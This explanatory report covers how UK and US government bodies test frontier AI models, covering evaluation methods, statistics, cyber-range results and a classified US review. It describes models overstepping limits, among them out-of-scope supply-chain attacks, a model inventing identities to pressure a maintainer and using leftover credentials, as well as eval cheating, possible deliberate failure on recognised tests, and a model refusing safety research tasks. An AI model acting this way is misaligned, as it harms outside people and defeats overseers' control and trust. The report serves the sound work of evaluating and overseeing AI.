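Test designers first work out how a model could lead to harm, then choose tasks to match. If they are worried about inexperienced criminals, for instance, the requests should look like those an inexperienced person would write. Several types of test are common, and each measures something different.

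Question sets test what a model knows and whether it can give useful instructions. The American institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical biology, such as interpreting DNA sequences. Human experts had already answered questions from the collection, so the institute could compare the model with people who hold doctorates. Question sets take little effort to run and cover many topics, but someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still fail when doing it. UK AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

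Long agent tasks measure whether a model can do the work itself. The testers connect the model to a program that sends it a description of the task and the available tools. The model replies with a command, and the program runs it on an isolated computer and returns the result. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Many cyber tasks hide a "flag", a piece of text that the model can reach only by breaking into the system, so a computer can mark the attempt. In the o1 test, the American institute used 40 such challenges from public hacking competitions and allowed up to 100 messages per attempt.

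Testers use simulated networks to measure whether a model can combine many steps into a full attack. They set up a group of computers that resembles a company's network, give the model a starting point and see how far it gets. A model might find the first weakness easily and then fail at a later stage. Testers can give credit for each stage, so they can see a model approaching a dangerous level before it completes the whole attack. However, these networks often lack active defenders, which makes an attack easier.

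Trials with human volunteers measure how much a model helps people, particularly novices. One group does a task with the model, another does it with existing tools such as internet search, and the testers compare the results. Of these tests, the trials come closest to answering what a government wants to know about misuse, because they show what the model adds to the help people already have. But they are slow, and the tasks have to be harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Before a release, their main use may be to help testers interpret quicker tests. If an earlier trial has shown which scores on a question set correspond to real help for novices, testers can use the question set as a quick warning.

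Safeguard tests estimate how much time and expertise an attacker would need to get forbidden help from the protected version of the model. Specialists look especially for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. They also check whether the company's monitoring detects the attempts, to estimate an attacker's chance of getting caught.

Some newer tests examine what a model does without a malicious user. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes a test of whether models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The testers found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety-relevant tasks. These refusals make the result harder to interpret because a model that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

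### Elicitation, runs and scoring

Before the model arrives, UK AISI writes its methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report, and has them reviewed. This saves time and makes it harder for testers to change the standard after seeing the results.

Once they have access, the testers begin elicitation, in which they try different prompts, settings and tools on a set of practice tasks, called the development set, and read the records to see what went wrong. A model may fail because it cannot solve a problem or because it typed a command in the wrong format, and only the first kind of failure reflects its ability. The testers then run the real tasks, which they have kept separate because tuning prompts on them would inflate the scores.

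In the o1 test, some faults remained after the full run, so staff returned to the practice tasks, reduced the faults and ran everything again. This is good practice, but it took up part of a limited period of access.

Computers do most of the scoring. They can directly check a multiple-choice answer or a flag, the hidden string a model must find in a hacking test. For open questions, experts write a marking guide, another AI model applies it, and the testers compare a sample of its marks with those of human experts.

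The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%. The published o1 results show a smaller increase, from 35% with one attempt to 45% with ten, partly because some tasks were too hard for the model however many times it tried.

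The more useful figure depends on the threat. Pass@10 is the better guide for hacking, because a hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked and can try again. A novice following instructions for a pathogen may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the reliability of a single answer matters more.

### What ten runs can show

Even with good elicitation, a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next, because its output is partly random. Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at the same simulated attack. The observed success rate is 30%, but the true rate, over an unlimited number of attempts, may be quite different.

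An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For three successes in ten attempts, the lower limit is the true rate at which three or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

| Successes in 10 runs | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
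|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | About 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 60% | About 26% to 88% |
| 0 | 0% | Up to about 26% (one-sided 95% bound) |

These ranges are very wide. A model that succeeded three times might be an unreliable attacker or one that succeeds more often than it fails. The first two ranges also overlap heavily, so a rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that a new model is better than an old one. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two such results, two equally good models with nine successes between them would split those successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

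The result with no successes is the easiest to misread. The chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, and the upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time could therefore fail all ten runs, though this is unlikely. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten about 60% of the time, but an attacker who made 50 attempts with it would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

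More runs narrow the range. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the range is about 21% to 40%. Testers need 59 runs without a success to put the one-sided upper bound below 5%, and 299 to put it below 1%.

All of these figures assume that the runs are independent and use the same model under the same conditions, and they account only for random variation. If a better prompt would have doubled the success rate, the interval would not show it. US AISI and UK AISI note that the error bars in the o1 report also do not reflect how the results might change with a different agent design. Both institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so an attacker with a larger budget might get more out of the model.

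### Working in a short testing window

Testers can easily repeat a multiple-choice question, which takes seconds, but repeating the most important tests is much harder. If one attack on a simulated network takes eight hours, 59 attempts run one after another take 472 hours, or nearly 20 days. Testers can run many copies of the model at once, but only if the developer provides enough computing capacity. Staff then have to read the records to find out whether the failures were real.

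UK AISI's answer is to test in tiers:

- Light tests are fully automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual elicitation and some expert work over one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests use extensive expert work, sometimes with human volunteers, and can take several weeks.

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), testing a model that needed all three tiers could easily take more than a month, longer than the maximum of 30 days' access that the United States seeks for its classified cyber review before a model is released to trusted partners. The light tests could also miss something, so that the deeper ones never happen. UK AISI acknowledges that it does not know how reliably the light tests predict the results of the deeper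 ones.

With only a few weeks, testers would do better to choose a few tasks that represent serious harm and run each many times. They should record partial progress, since a model that reaches the last stage of an attack in eight runs out of ten is much more worrying than one that never gets past the first, even if neither finishes. They should also report the number of runs, because ten failed attempts are useful evidence but don't prove that the model can't do the task.

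In a short testing period, evaluators can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. One confirmed success shows that an attack is possible under the test conditions, but even hundreds of failures don't completely rule it out.

### The report, the fix and the retest

The institutes gave OpenAI and Anthropic their initial findings before the two 2024 models were released. Findings have to be detailed enough for the developer to act on, but officials may not want to reveal their full methods or anything that touches on national security. UK AISI was still working out how to balance these needs when it described its procedure.

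If testers get past a safeguard, the developer can try to repair it. If testers find a dangerous capability, there may be no simple repair, and the developer has to decide whether to strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets the model or delay the release.

Developers can fix safeguards quickly. In July 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with another technique, the flaws allowed an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Studying the product before release helped CAISI find the flaws, though it found them only in the version that was already public.

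Other repairs take several rounds. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met roughly every week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. After one finding, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

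These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in showing that cooperation works. NIST also credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements. The testers had advantages a criminal would lack, such as inside knowledge of the safeguards and no risk of a ban, so some of the weaknesses they found would have been hard for anyone else to reach. But criminals have no deadline. A successful retest is also better evidence about the attacks the testers tried than about new ones.

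The developer decides when to stop fixing and release the model. US AISI and UK AISI said that their results did not indicate whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safe or suitable for release, and they planned more extensive tests once the model was public.

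## What government tests have found and how reliable they are

Most published government test results concern hacking, and most come from UK AISI; CAISI has published much less. Hacking is easier to report on than biology because a success rate on a practice network gives an attacker no instructions.

### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI runs its hardest hacking tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model has to take over a company network in 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

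The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of that range. The failure is therefore poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

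UK AISI then received a newer version of the same model. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in UK AISI's first report on it.

UK AISI also has a set of 95 shorter tasks, each testing a single skill. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 points, for unclear reasons. That is more than GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead, so these scores can't establish which model is better.

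By then UK AISI was running out of difficult tests. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each computer that looks for attacks. UK AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain control of the research systems.

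UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models in the title solved the range in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

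| Published | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
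| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The December result is statistically much stronger than the earlier ones, because twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

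But the test was easier than UK AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start. The range also had no security team watching it, and UK AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The result therefore shows that the models can get from a foothold inside a well-configured network to control of its most sensitive part, but not that they could get that foothold or avoid detection by people.

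### How fast hacking ability is growing

To compare models over time, UK AISI estimates a "time horizon" for each one. This is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. It estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If d is the doubling time in months, the growth over a year is:

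2^(12/d)

The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI said it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate does not depend much on any one model. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests models on software tasks.

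The evidence is weaker for long tasks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of all the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than the time horizon of any recent model.

### Open models, chemistry and biology

Hackers can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, unlike closed models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. A government that finds a new hacking ability in a closed model may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards.

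CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed one of these models, China's Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking, according to UK AISI's summary. Neither institute needs a voluntary agreement with the developer to test such models.

For chemistry and biology, UK AISI compares models with people who have doctorates or similar experience. These experts scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology ones. UK AISI reported that models had far surpassed the experts' score in biology and were catching up in chemistry. Since the experts got most of the biology questions wrong, a model can easily beat them and still make many mistakes. The institute also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and help when an experiment goes wrong, and reports considerable progress on both.

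In October 2026 UK AISI published a test of removing dangerous material from training data as a safeguard for biological models with public weights. This removed the dangerous ability without much damage to useful ones. However, someone might be able to restore the dangerous ability by training the model further.

### What models do without permission

Some tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. These are harder to design than capability tests, because testers have to find out what the model would do in situations they can't fully reproduce. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says these tests are still at an early stage.

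In September 2026, UK AISI put OpenAI models in a simulated security test and recorded whether they attacked software outside the limits of their task. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Some attacks continued even after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which systems the model could touch, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

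This seems to contradict OpenAI's system card for the same model, which describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding product, and counted 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. That is about 6 and 13 flags per 10,000 tasks.

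Both results may be correct, because OpenAI sampled everyday programming, while UK AISI set up a situation in which attacking outsiders would help the model finish its task. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a weaker but equally willing model would score lower. Astra behaved better than the older models in one respect: it often asked for permission before attacking, which they never did. However, it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

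The UK AISI figure is probably the more useful of the two for a government, because even a rare situation can cause a lot of damage when millions of people use a model. But the 29.2% comes from one simulated situation with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, so it is not an estimate of how often the model attacks anyone in normal use.

### Findings that led to changes

Test findings have led OpenAI to repair flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. The ChatGPT Agent case also shows the value of persistence. CAISI's staff first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws they had found. They discovered a way around those protections only after further work, according to OpenAI.

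The evidence that tests change releases is much weaker. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but published its finding about unsanctioned attacks on 28 September, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI gave the model a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards, but based that rating on its own investigation. According to OpenAI, the model found and combined flaws in a browser and in a hardened operating system during that investigation. The Zero Energy result came almost three months later.

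The American government has intervened in model releases, but CAISI's tests do not seem to have been the reason. Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed GPT-5.6.

Even if a test does not lead to changes in a model, it can still help the people the model might be used against. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, take offline any old systems they cannot protect, and practise responding to an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, admitted that none of this advice was new but argued that the urgency was new. He also warned against treating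 the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### Comparing UK AISI and CAISI

Transformer argues that UK AISI has been better than CAISI at finding weaknesses. Its evidence is that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

The difference is real and fits with UK AISI's larger budget and staff. But the comparison covers only two documents, and companies decide what goes into them. They may leave out CAISI's findings because these are classified or because the centre asked them to. CAISI's best-documented success, finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent, is public because OpenAI chose to describe it in a blog post.

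CAISI also has fewer ways to publicise its work, because in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared on UK AISI's website in July, so working with UK AISI may now be one of the few ways for CAISI's results to become public. The claim is therefore well supported if it means that UK AISI gets more credit in recent system cards. It is much less certain that UK AISI finds more, since nobody outside government can count CAISI's unpublished findings.

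### Short access and changing versions

A short test can miss behaviour that appears only over weeks of use. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic added a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when Anthropic was monitoring the model's use inside the company. The institute argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on releasing a model in stages and monitoring its behaviour. If Anthropic could miss such behaviour in its own model, outsiders with a few weeks of access could too.

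Sometimes testers get no access. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly decided to withhold new models from UK AISI in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. UK AISI did get OpenAI's latest models for the Zero Energy range, but it has published no results on that range for any other company, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's models are unusually good at hacking or whether its competitors' models could do the same.

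Testers may also receive a different version of a model from the one customers get. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but only the newer one finished Cooling Tower. The newer version also succeeded six times on The Last Ones, up from three, though that improvement could easily be chance. UK AISI nevertheless warns that its estimate of what the best models can do can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. A government that tests a model only once may therefore be relying on an out-of-date score.

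### Low budgets, outgrown tests and cheating

A model's score depends heavily on how much computation the testers allow. When UK AISI measures time horizons, it gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable with those of older models. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million, and newer models' scores were still rising at that limit. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that raising such limits changes both a model's score and how fast the best models appear to improve.

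Removing the limit would create a different problem. The best models would get almost everything right, so the tests couldn't show which model is more dangerous, or how much more dangerous the next one is. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, a harder test range, and both Astra models then solved it in every completed run. If models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it will more than double in the time it takes to build such a range. Testers therefore have to design for models much better than those available when they start, but their forecast for Zero Energy was far too low.

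UK AISI describes its results for the Astra models as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable for budgets and tools, since an attacker with more of either could probably do better, but other faults make scores too high. The configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models a head start, and the models faced no security team, whereas many real attackers would face one.

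Models also cheat by reaching the goal without using the skill that the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If testers don't notice, they may record an ability that the model does not have. They can catch much of the cheating by reading the records of each run, but a single run on Zero Energy can use tens of millions of tokens, far more than a person could read closely.

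### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. According to Failure First's analysis of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic found signs about 29% of the time that the model suspected a test, even when it did not write this down. The figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, so the rate in a government's tests could be higher or lower.

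In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. Testers can't assume that leaving the word "test" out of the instructions will keep an agent from realizing it is being tested.

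When a model recognises a test, the result can change in either direction. The model may act more carefully than usual if it treats the situation as a possible check on its behaviour, or less carefully if it treats it as a game in which no real person would get hurt. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI considers this the main limitation of its September result, and OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation in its own tests of Astra's behaviour.

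Capability tests are less vulnerable to models recognising that they are being tested, at least when the model succeeds. A model that knows it is in a simulated network still has to find a way through it. But it could also fail on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model can recognise tests.

### Tests that reach the outside world

In July 2026, one of UK AISI's tests affected real people. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs the models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task.

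In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. As part of the same effort, the model sent real people messages and files, some containing harmful code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. UK AISI found no evidence that any of this had caused real harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented harm.

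Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent's misbehaviour made it easier for the next to misbehave. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and Sol used a login token left by another company's agent, according to OpenAI (2026).

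The models were trying to solve the challenge, and mistakes in the test design contributed to the result. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The prompt listed the networks that the models could attack but did not explain what they could do on the internet. These mistakes do not fully explain the result, because some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is also uncertain whether Mythos 5 understood that the people were real.

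UK AISI stopped the test within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, but the activity had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself. The institute then scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

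The consequences for testing lasted for months. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. Anthropic also halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities in July, the same month it disclosed that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during other tests. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees to internet access and weaker safeguards when outsiders test its models.

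A halt like this is a sensible precaution, but it leaves governments relying on the developer's own results just when there is new evidence that its models are dangerous. The safer test conditions also make the tests less realistic. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the Astra models could not download tools or look anything up, which a real attacker could do.

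## The classified United States review of cyber capabilities

UK AISI publishes many of its hacking results, but the United States has set up a review of the same ability that uses secret tests. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let federal agencies examine a model before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the main decision. The order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about three pages long. The administration has refused to publish the more detailed framework that followed.

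### How the review works

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

The order gives no examples of the tests and no figure for the threshold. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the agencies have wide discretion over which hacking abilities count, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. European and Californian thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training, but this one depends on what a model can do, so it could cover a small, cheaply trained model that hacks well. But a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will qualify.

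A developer can ask the government instead, even during the model's development. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

The NSA director then makes the determination after consulting several other officials. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the director chooses the threshold or applies it to a particular model. IAPS, a think tank, interprets the determination as the power to decide which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it includes both powers. That is probably how it works in practice, since few people outside the NSA will see the test results.

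If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers only three days still meets the terms.

The 30 days count back from the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer releases a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, officials could have access from 2 August, 60 days before the public release. The agencies have to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and the order does not specify whether that testing counts toward the 30 days.

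Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of who might get access to covered models. The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The review could therefore help defenders even if it never delays a release.

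The agencies have unequal parts in this process:

| Body | Designing the review | Deciding whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Leads, with two others | Director decides |
| CISA | Leads, with two others | Director gives advice |
| Treasury | Leads, with two others | No named role |
| National Cyber Director | Gives advice | Gives advice |
| President's science adviser | Gives advice | Gives advice |
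| Commerce Department, through NIST | Gives advice | No named role |

### Licensing and confidentiality

The order expressly rules out using the review as a basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Even if the NSA found that a model could break into almost any network, the review would give nobody the power to stop its release. Officials would have to persuade the developer or use another law.

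Government access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These rules mainly protect the developer. The limits on use could be important, because the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and would have its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws. The order leaves the terms to the framework.

The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has wrongly labelled its model would need another legal basis for a challenge. The order provides no new money either, so the agencies have to pay for the work from their existing budgets.

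### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

The draft order asked developers to submit covered models up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate within the government, with some officials worried that advanced models would make cyberattacks much more dangerous. The signed order reduced the maximum to 30 days.

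Little else seems to have changed. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. One small addition requires the Commerce Secretary to act through the director of NIST, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The objections therefore appear to have shortened the government's access without reducing the NSA's authority.

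The companies had a reasonable point about the delay, because a 90-day review could last until the next model is ready. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and UK AISI published results for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 89 days later.

But the shorter period makes it much harder to establish that a model is safe. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per run on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range. At that speed, testers running one attempt after another could complete 16 runs in 30 days or 50 in 90 days. Sixteen failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 17%, while 50 failures would lower that limit to about 6%. Testers could complete more runs by using several copies at once.

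### Why a voluntary review may work like a duty

In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the order as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". The firm calls the section on frontier models the most consequential part for developers and stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

Companies can refuse to provide early access, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected to this, saying, "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The NSA can test a model once it is on sale, or download it if the developer publishes the weights. A company that refuses to cooperate may get the label anyway, after losing its chance to explain the results or fix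 weaknesses in private.

The order attaches no penalty to the label. Any pressure comes from the government's other powers, which developers have seen the administration use to impose export controls on Anthropic's models and delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company planning an expensive launch has a strong reason to cooperate with officials who might otherwise interrupt it. This makes the lawyers' expectation plausible, at least for the largest American developers. A small company, or one outside the United States, has less to lose by refusing.

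The number of participating companies is not public. By late August the programme was under way, and an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Without a list, outsiders can't tell whether any major developer has refused.

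### Biology, loss of control and internal use

The review covers only hacking. A model could be very good at helping someone build a biological weapon and not become a covered frontier model, because the benchmark does not test for that. CAISI still handles biological and chemical risks, and its tasks include developing voluntary standards on biosecurity and chemical misuse, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A developer may therefore have to deal with two parts of the government about the same model.

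The review also leaves out most of the problem of losing control of a model. Hacking ability is relevant because a model trying to escape a test environment may have to break through its defences. But a benchmark of ability does not measure whether a model will attack someone without being told to. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differed greatly in UK AISI's test of unrequested attacks.

Another part of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking. This covers people who use AI agents for crime, but it doesn't clearly apply when an agent breaks into a company's systems on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

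The order also leaves a gap for models kept for internal use. The 30 days of access come before a planned release, and a developer that uses its best hacking model only internally has no release planned. It could still consult the government about the model, but the order gives it little reason to.

### One official sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' main criticism of the review, published in October 2026, is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch the mistake. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also criticizes the classified benchmark.

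Secrecy has a practical benefit because it keeps the tests out of developers' training data. That is a reason to hide the test questions from developers, but not from every independent expert.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department (now officially the Department of War) bring in outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit organisations that do research for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity.

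The assessors would check the evaluations, and federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services through a similar arrangement called FedRAMP. The federation believes the centres would be independent of AI developers because their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

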